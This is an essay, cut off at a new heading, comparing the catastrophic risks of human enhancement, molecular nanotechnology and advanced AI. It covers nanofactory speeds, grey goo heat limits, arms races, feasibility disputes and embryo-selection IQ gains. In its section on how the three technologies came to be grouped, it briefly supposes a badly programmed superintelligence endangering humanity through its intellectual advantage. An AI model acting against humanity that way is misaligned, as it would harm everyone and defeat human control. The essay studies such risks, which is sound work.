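# Human enhancement, molecular nanotechnology and advanced AI: comparing their catastrophic risks and setting priorities

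## What are the three technologies, and why are they compared?

Some writers on humanity's long-term future regard human enhancement, molecular nanotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as possible causes of a worldwide catastrophe. Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetics, devices or other technology to raise human capacities beyond their normal range. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of molecular machines, under programmed control, to build things by positioning reactive molecules. Advanced AI is AI that exceeds human ability, up to superintelligence, which would greatly outperform humans in nearly all domains. Each technology has a modest form that people already use, but the fears concern a much more powerful form that nobody has built.

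### What exists and what people expect

A healthy person who drinks coffee to be more alert than usual in an exam is using a mild form of human enhancement, which no one considers a threat to civilisation. The expected forms would change the body far more deeply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that genetic engineering was close to letting parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. Choosing genes to have a more intelligent child would be cognitive enhancement, which aims to improve intelligence, memory, attention or judgement. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom adds drugs that change personality and moral character, and control over ageing. Someone who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death would live about a thousand years on average.

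The word "nanotechnology" has had two meanings since at least 1990, when an article in Whole Earth Review contrasted how two men used it. Rick Danheiser, a chemistry professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it to mean synthetic organic chemistry, which already put atoms into precise arrangements. K. Eric Drexler, an author then visiting Stanford's computer science department, meant a future technology of self-replicating microscopic robots that would handle matter atom by atom. The tiny zinc oxide and titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen fit Danheiser's meaning better than Drexler's, because manufacturers make them in bulk without moving individual molecules into place.

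Drexler's version would work more like a factory. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started in the late 1980s, describes an automated plant with conveyor belts, rollers and robot arms, a million times smaller than a real one and a million times faster. Drexler published a specific design in 1992, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises. Small organic molecules in solution would enter through a mechanism that sorts and orients them. Mill-like machines would join them into parts, and mechanical arms would join those parts into larger ones, through ten stages of ever larger machines. After about an hour, a finished object would come out, weighing about a kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres. The usual name for this factory form is atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

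The familiar form of AI is a chatbot that answers questions and drafts letters. The most advanced form expected is superintelligence, which Bostrom describes as far more effective than human brains in every intellectual activity, including strategy, scientific analysis and invention. An example would be a machine that could run a research laboratory without people, and do it better than the best human staff. Existing and expected forms are harder to separate for AI than for nanotechnology, because developers reach stronger systems by improving the ones already in use.

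An expected technology is one that nobody has built yet but that known science seems to allow. Faster-than-light travel does not qualify, since physics as now understood rules it out. Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical changes to human biology will ever come whether they think such changes are impossible or just a long way off. The same question applies to molecular nanotechnology and advanced AI. Someone can expect a molecular factory to be built even if they think it is two hundred years away.

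The risks of these technologies are hard to judge because they can't be estimated by counting past accidents. Asteroid impacts have left a physical record, and Bostrom cites an estimate that a body a kilometre or more across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years. No such record exists for molecular factories or superintelligent machines. Mishaps with today's AI systems are evidence about stronger systems only to the extent that the two are alike. Humanity's survival so far isn't much comfort either, because these are threats "we have no track record of surviving", as Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, adds that the long-run effects of a technological revolution are hard to foresee because it can reshape culture and perhaps human nature. Changing human nature is close to being the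 purpose of human enhancement.

### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer. Probability is the best current subjective estimate that the bad outcome will happen. Scope and intensity together give six types of risk, and his examples fill the grid:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
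|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples their prospects for good, as a life sentence in prison does for one person. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophic risk is any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover, so the term covers existential risks and the graver endurable ones. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable risks, though he notes that endurable does not mean acceptable.

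The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length, gave the best-known reason for treating the existential cell of the grid separately. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and only the second war would end all the human history that could fill that time. The argument depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist, so someone who gives them little weight will see a smaller difference between the two wars.

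The definition covers more than extinction. A world government that permanently halted progress would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived under it. The definition also refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom therefore says that if people altered themselves until they were no longer the same biological species, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became. Permanently preventing all such changes might itself be a catastrophe. Readers who want to protect the human species as it is now will reject this view and count some kinds of enhancement as disasters by definition. Much of the disagreement about enhancement begins with what counts as a catastrophe, before anyone estimates a probability.

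Because the definition uses subjective probability, a catastrophe can count as a risk even if it later proves physically impossible. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recounts that the fear came from a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller, that a revised calculation cut the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and that Teller says he was later able to dismiss the prospect entirely. The catastrophe was physically impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as the first existential risk of human making, because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew. He later gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for a person who cannot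 tell. On this view, a molecular factory that turns out to be unbuildable can still be a real risk today, with whatever probability the present evidence supports, though that may be very small.

### How the grouping arose

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) starts from the idea that all technology rests on arranging atoms, and that people still do this by primitive methods, whether chipping flint or machining aluminium for spacecraft (Drexler 2023, *Engines of Creation 2.0*). Drexler argued that better methods could bring cheap goods and cures for most diseases, with artificial intelligences helping to find them. In a long section on dangers, he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. As a defence, he proposed a shield of protective nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere.

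Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the book in the 1980s and came away cheerful. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In 1999 a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical, so he reread Drexler and was dismayed by how little he had remembered of the section on dangers. By then he had also met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts of intelligent robots alarmed him. His resulting essay, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as GNR and treated intelligent machines as part of robotics.

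Joy's argument links the three technologies through self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many", and an engineered virus or a microscopic machine could also copy itself. A single release could therefore do damage far out of proportion to the effort behind it. Joy also thought that weapons based on the three technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups and even individuals could cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Since companies were developing the three technologies for profit, he expected commercial pressure to sustain their development.

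Joy rejected Drexler's shield because he thought a system able to hunt replicators everywhere might attack the biosphere itself. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant stopping the development of technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As precedents, he cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the later treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons.

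Kurzweil (2000) replied that October that the developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Bostrom objected more specifically that no ban can fully stop a technology that has large commercial value and needs neither rare materials nor big plants, and that a single breach could be enough if a machine replicates in the wild. He preferred to influence the order in which technologies arrive, a policy he named differential technological development. His objection is hard for Joy to answer, because Joy's own reasons for alarm, easy access and commercial demand, would also make relinquishment very difficult to enforce. Joy conceded part of the point, writing that GNR technologies do not divide neatly into civil and military uses and that policing them would require giving up a good deal of privacy.

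Joy's essay considered a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020. Self-replication is also an imperfect common factor. It is central to the danger of a plague, but the badly programmed superintelligence Bostrom describes would be dangerous because of its enormous intellectual advantage, even if there were only one copy.

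Bostrom's 2002 paper placed nanotechnology, superintelligence and engineered viruses in a longer list with nuclear war and asteroids, and ranked them by their likelihood of causing extinction. The "most severe existential risks of this century", he writes more bluntly in his 2009 essay, "derive from expected technological developments". He names viruses as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV, nanotechnological weapons more destructive than thermonuclear bombs, and superintelligent machines whose actions could decide whether humanity has a future.

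Human enhancement is not on that list. The biological danger there is an engineered disease, and a man-made plague is also Joy's main worry about genetics. Joy discusses remaking people mostly under robotics. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with their machines, eventually by downloading their minds, and so to come close to immortality. Joy doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand, feared that "on this path our humanity may well be lost", and thought that pursuing near immortality would raise the risk of extinction. He gives much less space to the genetic redesign of people, but says that splitting humanity into several unequal species would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. In Bostrom's 2009 essay, enhancement comes later, among the changes to expect if humanity avoids disaster. His 2002 paper includes intelligence augmentation among the technologies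 most worth promoting, because it could help against many risks at once, although he admits in a note that it would also make evil people better at getting what they want. In 2013 he linked most of the biggest risks to breakthroughs in human power over the external world "or our own biology", which is broad enough to include enhancement as a hazard. Enhancement therefore belongs in the comparison both because it may be dangerous and because it may help people cope with nanotechnology and AI.

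The grouping has since loosened. The overview of leading risks in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) has headings for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and global totalitarianism, but none for nanotechnology or human enhancement. The chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that focusing on separate hazards is too narrow, because processes that look minor individually can still contribute to an existential outcome, and because the focus restricts the policies people consider. This is a fair objection to comparing the three technologies, which may well act together. But governments and foundations have to fund particular projects, so they need some view of which dangers are worse and which are easier to reduce.

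Any comparison has to ask both how bad each technology could be and where effort should go first. The worst danger of the three could be a poor place to start if nobody knows how to reduce it, and a lesser one could come first if it is expected sooner or if dealing with it would make the others easier to handle. Other things equal, Bostrom counts a risk as more serious when human action can change its probability. He remarked in 2002 that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risks but very little difference if spent on world peace.

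## How could molecular nanotechnology cause a catastrophe, and can it be built?

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked briefly into atomically precise manufacturing (APM) and knew of no argument that existing forms of nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes, could cause a global catastrophe (*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, 2015). A factory that could make almost any industrial product, including more factories, would be much more dangerous. The size of the danger depends on how fast the factory could work, what it would consume and whether anyone can build it.

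### How a nanofactory would work

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing molecules in a solution, where the molecules drift and collide until the right ones react. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes a nanofactory, a machine the size of a desktop or larger that would take in small molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Tiny devices would hold these molecules, and gears and motors would carry them to the exact spot where they should react, so much less would depend on chance collisions. A data file would set the position and order of the steps, as in a 3D printer.

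The speed comes from the short distances. If parts one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart moved past a device at 10 centimetres a second, the device could carry out 100 million reactions every second. Drexler cuts this to one million to be cautious, and allows for the larger machines that would join the small parts together. He still concludes that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. No single device in the factory could copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that each would be specialised, and that only the whole population working together could build a second factory.

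Drexler had made the detailed technical case in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities that he claims there, while admitting that its staff did not fully understand what many of them meant. These are the ones that bear most on risk:

| Capability | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|
| Precision in placing reactive molecules | About 0.1 nanometres |
| Assembly steps | More than 1 million per device per second |
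| Time to build a one-kilogram object | Under 10,000 seconds |
| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt |
| Strength of large components under tension | More than 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals |
| Time for a production system to double its own capital | Under 10,000 seconds |

The doubling time matters most. A system that doubled its mass every 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, would double about 8.6 times a day. If it started at one kilogram, it would reach about 400 kilograms after a day and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms after a week. That is more than 300 times the mass of all living things on Earth, which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas puts at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000).

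Limits on raw materials, energy and heat would stop the growth long before then. Drexler estimates, and Freitas accepts, that making a kilogram of carbon-rich product would use about 100 megajoules. A factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds would then need about 10 kilowatts per kilogram of its mass, as much as several electric kettles. After five days, it would be giving off as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun.

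In practice, the owners would run out of power much sooner. A large, one-gigawatt power station could support about 100 tonnes of factory, and a one-kilogram system could grow to that size in two days. The factory could then make about 860 tonnes of goods a day, but it could not keep doubling unless it also built new sources of power. The danger comes from these first few days of growth, which are physically more plausible than the totals at the end of the week.

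### New weapons and arms races

The simplest way a nanofactory could cause a catastrophe is if somebody used it to make weapons. Open Philanthropy gives three reasons why this would be easier than making weapons today. A nanofactory could make everything modern industry makes and more, out of abundant materials. It could make more nanofactories. It would also speed up design, because engineers could build and test a new part on the spot. The staff guessed that the most worrying products would include new types of drone and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that would be much easier to produce than existing ones.

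The weapons could also be cheap. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that production could eventually cost, at least in principle, between $1 and $1,000 a kilogram, with raw materials as the main expense. Joy feared weapons that would require only knowledge. Nanofactories would bring such weapons much closer, but they rearrange atoms and cannot turn one element into another, so someone who used one to make centrifuges would still have to find uranium.

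Whether a small group could make such weapons depends on what kind of factory it could get. Drexler suggests that manufacturers could build nanofactories that make only a narrow range of safe products, and he thinks users would find these factories very hard to convert. Governments would presumably keep unrestricted factories for themselves. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and co-author with Mike Treder of the nanotechnology chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is particularly worried about how governments would use them.

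In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix points out that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month. At that rate, a country that started ten days before a rival would have about 1,000 times as many factories for as long as both kept doubling. Phoenix thinks that a country with a sufficient lead could gain a decisive military advantage, and that the expectation of this could set off an arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

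Nuclear weapons deter rival governments because each can be fairly sure that the other could retaliate. Phoenix doubts that nanotechnology would deter them in the same way, because the methods of attack and defence would be varied and change quickly, leaving each side unsure what the other could do. He also expects attack to be much easier than defence. A government might therefore wreck a rival's technical base, or impose very intrusive surveillance on it, before the rival had any nanofactories. The race could cause a war even if the technology later proved disappointing, provided that governments believed in it.

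The thousandfold advantage is less secure than it sounds. Extra factories are of little use to an army without tested weapon designs, and the need for power would soon slow the leader down. A country that started ten days late but had a much larger electricity supply might catch up, at least until one side's factories were producing solar cells in large quantities. These limits make a sudden victory less likely, but they do little to calm a government that cannot see how far its rival has got, and Phoenix's argument depends mainly on that government's fear.

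Drexler accepts that the arms problem is serious and that current policy offers no effective way to stop a country from developing nanofactories independently. He recommends that countries develop them cooperatively and openly. He also worries that a debate centred on weapons would make matters worse. APM could ease shortages of energy, clean water and other resources, so a government that wanted it to win wars over resources would be preparing for conflicts that APM could make obsolete. This argument is reasonable for wars over resources, but it is weaker for a government that fears attack for other reasons, since abundant resources would not reduce the threat from a rival's drones.

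Phoenix has some hope that the threats will never materialise. He notes that biotechnology has many dangerous uses that nobody has pursued, and that petrol might once have sounded alarming, but using it to start fires did not become a major threat. Neither comparison is close, because petrol cannot copy itself and biotechnology has not yet given any country the means to multiply its whole arsenal in a few days.

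### Grey goo

Drexler's 1986 warning was about artificial "bacteria" rather than factories. Each would be a self-contained microscopic machine with its own arms, chemical processors and computer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces a passage in which he allows such a machine a billion atoms, several times more than he thinks it would need, and a working speed of a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into almost 70 billion. In a bottle of chemicals, the machines would stop copying themselves when the chemicals ran out. "Grey goo" is the name for what might happen if they could feed on the natural environment instead.

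Such a machine would be far harder to design than a factory. According to GiveWell's notes, Phoenix said it would need a nanofactory small enough to move about, an equally small processor for raw materials, an efficient computer and a means of harvesting, and it would have to be too small for people to clean up easily. He added that it would serve no practical purpose. He expects other dangers from APM well before grey goo becomes a realistic possibility, though he thinks someone will probably try to make it eventually.

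Freitas supposed that somebody had solved all these problems, and calculated how fast the machines could consume the biosphere. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. Freitas's smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and would copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, one such machine could multiply into 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

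Several things would slow it down. The wind blows at about 10 metres a second on average, so airborne machines from a single release would need about a month to spread around the globe. An attacker could avoid most of this delay by releasing them in many places. Living matter also contains much less sulphur than the machine designs Freitas examined, so gathering enough could make copying up to 41 times slower. He regards waste heat as a tighter limit on speed.

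The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the rate of radiation rises with the fourth power of the surface temperature. If replicators add heat, the surface warms until the planet radiates the extra heat away. Freitas considers the last round of copying, in which the machines convert the remaining half of the biosphere. The shortest time it could take without exceeding a chosen temperature is

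t = E / (R − S)

where E is the heat that the machines release in that round, R is the rate at which the Earth radiates heat at the chosen temperature, and S is the rate at which it takes in sunlight. At 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machine, destroying the biosphere with only about 4°C of warming would take about 20 months. If the average surface temperature rose to 27°C, the slow final stage would take about seven months. That stage would begin early, when the machines made up only about 0.001% of the mass of the biosphere and had 17 doublings still to go. Faster machines would run hotter and would be easier to detect. Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would give people time to respond in every case he examined.

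The conclusion depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler has suggested that very efficient chemistry might need a thousandth as much energy, in which case the last round could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the world's water. Freitas replies that nobody has a design that efficient, and that early machines would be unlikely to do much better than plants, which use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, even after a very long period of evolution. Peter McCluskey objected, in a reply to Freitas, that goo could destroy the biosphere without turning it into copies of itself, so the right figure is the least energy that would disable living things. He thought that destruction could spread about ten times faster than the heat calculation suggests.

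In one of Freitas's own examples, airborne replicators take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, so they do not depend on living matter. They would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, which existing instruments could detect, and all of it after 2 days, leaving about three and a half hours to respond. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators earlier, and Freitas proposes that a fleet of defensive machines could then sweep the air with an extremely fine net, though the fleet would have to be ready beforehand. McCluskey was disturbed by the paper's implication that detection is the hardest part of the problem, and pointed out that people have known about wildfires and AIDS and still not been able to stop them.

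Freitas also considers a deliberate attack in which the replicators quietly copy themselves up to a certain number, then stop copying and start destroying. While the replicators are copying themselves, defenders have an advantage because breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one, and because their own machines need not spend effort on copying. Once the destruction begins, only defences prepared in advance remain fully effective. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that defences against replicators should be feasible but would take considerable effort to develop and deploy. The heat limit is therefore more reassuring about replicators that consume everything indiscriminately than about replicators designed for an attack.

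An accident is much less likely than an attack, because manufacturing has no use for free-living replicators. Phoenix and Drexler made this case in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). Drexler summarised their argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), writing that systems that do not replicate themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to make things. The machinery in a nanofactory would stay where its builders put it and depend on them for materials, energy and instructions, so, like a car plant, it could not escape and live in a forest. Freitas had reached a similar view in 2000, writing that replicators able to eat the whole biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to create and were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone.

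Drexler complained in the same article that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate and distracted from competition between states, although his own book had started much of that talk. The 2004 argument removes a reason to fear a factory accident, but it does not reduce the danger of weapons and arms races, because a set of fixed machines can still double in number by building another set.

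### The dispute over feasibility

All of these dangers assume that somebody can build a nanofactory. Scientists have disputed this for decades, often without agreeing on which claim was in dispute. *Engines of Creation* covered a wide range of things that future machines might make. *Nanosystems* argued more cautiously for factories that would use fewer materials and make a smaller range of products, so an objection to the first book may not apply to the second.

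The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate who debated Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*. By Drexler's account, Smalley attacked the idea of a machine that could make an impossibly wide range of things. Drexler had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading, but he had also written that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. He now says that the popular picture of building "atom by atom" is technically inaccurate, because his devices would guide reactions between molecules rather than manipulate single atoms. These clarifications answer the charge that he promised a machine that could make anything, but they do not show that guided reactions would be reliable enough for factory-scale production. None of the people Open Philanthropy consulted suggested that the debate had settled the matter.

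In a 2004 report, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed literature, and that it had found no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. But the report was mostly about other kinds of nanotechnology and discussed molecular nanotechnology on only two pages. The sources for those pages were the debate between Smalley and Drexler, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Open Philanthropy thought that the pages concerned the assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, and that the criticism might not apply to the later factory design.

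The US National Academies examined the question more directly in 2006, at Congress's request. Their committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it did not trust them as a guide to what engineers could eventually build. It said that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This was partly because Drexler was calculating what a future industry might be able to do, whereas scientists usually run experiments and engineers usually design things they can build fairly soon. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the links between his theoretical models and real chemistry.

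Some proponents, like critics, recognise that proposals lack detail on how to get from a single working device to a whole factory. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix reviewed earlier proposals for combining many small fabricators into a system that could make a large product. He found that each gave too little detail to estimate how difficult or useful it would be in practice, and he set out his own architecture to fill the gap.

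Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, disputes the path to the factory. Drexler proposes to begin with soft biological materials in water and use each generation of machines to build a harder and more capable one, until the process works without water and makes materials like diamond. Jones thinks it is completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, although he cannot rule it out on specific technical grounds. He blames slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blames a lack of agreement about feasibility and the route to take, which has left research without a common goal.

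Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, says in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) that APM is probably feasible in principle, but only for a fairly narrow set of materials. He considers silicon more promising than diamond-like materials because researchers can more easily prepare large, flat silicon surfaces with few defects. His disagreement with Drexler over materials may be smaller than it appears, since Drexler's factory would also use a limited range. But Moriarty sees very substantial engineering problems even where the chemistry works, including how to build larger objects, produce them in quantity, correct mistakes and see what the machine is building.

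Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of APM's feasibility. Its review was brief, drew on conversations with only five people, and gave a lot of space to Drexler's view. The review discloses that the staff member who prepared it had once worked with him. Even so, its sceptical sources did not claim that APM breaks a law of physics. Living cells offer some support for the idea, since their molecular machines already build complicated molecules to a pattern. But these machines work in water with a limited set of building blocks, so they are much better evidence for the soft machines Drexler wants to begin with than for the dry factory he wants to end with.

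The lack of a refutation does not make the factory likely, because it is very difficult to prove that no possible arrangement of atoms would work, and few scientists have tried. Moriarty said it was hard to find people in his field who knew Drexler's work well. The critics have given strong reasons to expect great difficulty and a long delay, but no good reason to set the probability of building the factory at zero.

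### How close is it?

The most direct form of atomic construction uses a scanning probe microscope, which has a tip fine enough to move single atoms. IBM researchers used one to spell the company's initials on a surface. By 2014, when GiveWell spoke to Moriarty, who works with these instruments, other researchers had swapped a tin atom on the tip for a silicon atom on a surface. Most of the work still involved pushing, pulling or sliding atoms across flat surfaces, and very little of it joined them into new molecules. Nobody had built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling the path of each atom. A probe also handles only one atom at a time, which is far too slow for making anything large enough to see.

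Unlike the probe, DNA nanotechnology can build enormous numbers of structures at once. In a technique called DNA origami, strands of DNA in the same solution fold themselves into a shape chosen by a designer. The parts have to bind weakly at first, so they can slide into place, and strongly later, so the product holds together. Moriarty said in 2014 that researchers had very little idea how to get from structures 20 nanometres across to structures a millimetre across. That is a 50,000-fold increase in length, and the result would still be a passive object, not a machine that makes other things.

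Drexler would use such methods to build a kind of 3D printer that works in water. Tiny light-controlled motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the water would attach there. The parts would be soft, and heat would jiggle them too much to position small molecules accurately, so the device would be several generations short of a nanofactory. Drexler has not written at length about how engineers would move from wet machines to dry ones, the step that Jones doubts.

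Proteins are another possible material for these early machines. AI programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein will fold into, have made it easier to design with proteins. But by 2022 researchers had not used protein structures to hold other molecules in position while they reacted, which would perhaps be the first real step on Drexler's route. Better design software helps with the early stages but not with the problems of scale, error correction and dry operation.

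Very little money has gone directly into APM. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards APM anywhere. Phoenix estimated worldwide spending on it at about $1 million a year in 2014. A rough guess from 2022 was $10 million to $100 million a year, mostly at the company Zyvex and in a project at Canadian Bank Note, both of which use scanning probes. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different work as relevant. Jones thought about £10 million a year for ten years would be enough to produce progress in the field, so slow progress so far is weak evidence about what a well-funded programme could achieve.

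Forecasts of when molecular nanotechnology will arrive differ widely. Drexler said in 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organized and focused effort might possibly produce them in that time. No such effort followed. Moriarty was extremely sceptical of Kurzweil's forecast that advanced forms would arrive in the 2030s. His optimistic estimate was that probes might build very small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, around 2044. He thought advanced APM was extremely unlikely before then.

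In 2022, a researcher with a doctorate in a relevant field estimated how likely a slightly broader class of technologies, with abilities like those of a nanofactory, might be to arrive by 2040. The researcher guessed 1 to 2% without transformative AI, which means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The possibility that such AI would come first and speed up the work raised the total to 4 or 5%. The researcher put the chance that the technology is feasible at all between 20% and 70%, and the middle of the expected range of dates, if it is feasible, at about 2110. The researcher stressed that all these numbers were rough and unstable. They are most useful for showing that a person can take the danger seriously and still expect nothing to happen for several decades.

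A long delay would matter less if the technology could arrive without warning. Most of the people Open Philanthropy consulted thought sudden progress was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed APM in secret. According to GiveWell's notes, Phoenix thought a secret programme might need only about ten years and could avoid notice by hiring competent physicists and chemists who were not famous enough for anyone to miss their publications. He had earlier thought open development by academics and hobbyists was the more dangerous course, but had come to prefer it because it would be gradual and would make it harder for one country to gain a commanding lead.

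## How could human enhancement cause a catastrophe?

Clinics already sell a weak form of human enhancement, whereas nobody has built a nanofactory. Some arguments that enhancement could cause a catastrophe concern changes to people's descendants, and others concern minds moved into computers. How worrying these arguments are depends partly on how quickly people could change, which we can roughly estimate for genetic enhancement.

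### How fast could genetic enhancement work?

Embryo selection is the method closest to ordinary medicine. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a score that predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then choose the embryo with the best score. Nobody alters any genes, so the child inherits a combination that its parents could have passed on by chance.

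The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R² / 2)

where E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the predictor explains. R² is halved because only about half of the relevant genetic variation occurs among siblings. The rest lies between families, and parents choosing among their own embryos cannot use it. With ten embryos and a predictor that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

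| Embryos to choose from | Gain if R² is 5% | Gain if R² is 10% | Gain if R² is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 18.8 points |

Published estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection differ mainly because they assume different genetic predictors. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which corresponds to a predictor that explains half of the variation in IQ. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. A large genetic study by Lee and colleagues in 2018 produced scores that explained 7 to 10% of the variation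 in cognitive performance.

Even a gain of 5 IQ points is probably optimistic for most couples. Many have fewer than ten usable embryos, and some embryos fail to implant. Predictors are also less accurate when comparing siblings, because part of their accuracy comes from differences in family circumstances, which siblings share. Two siblings typically differ by about 12 IQ points, so the child with the best score will often not be the cleverest.

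The effect on a whole population would be small at first. If embryo selection added 5 IQ points in one of every hundred births, the average IQ of children born that year would rise by 0.05 points. The selected children would be nearly three times as likely to have an IQ above 145, but the total number of children above that level would rise by only about 2%. A child conceived in late 2026 will turn 18 in 2045 and is unlikely to be running a laboratory before the 2050s.

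Shulman and Bostrom also described a way to get much larger gains. Researchers would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, repeating this for several generations before any child was born. They estimated that five rounds could raise IQ by up to 65 points. Biologists have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but by 2025 they had not done so with human cells. If they succeed, gains will no longer be as slow as calculated above, although the children will still take two decades to grow up.

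In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, offered parents embryo scores that included predicted IQ. Heritable genome editing could go further, because it can add variants that neither parent carries. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent disease. Intelligence is a much harder target than a disease caused by one gene, because scientists would have to know which of thousands of variants affect it and then change many of them at once.

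Brain implants could enhance people who are already adults. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and the patient, who is paralysed, used it to move a computer cursor. So far such devices have restored abilities lost through injury or illness, and an implant that made a healthy person much cleverer would be a far greater advance.

### Cleverer people and deadlier weapons

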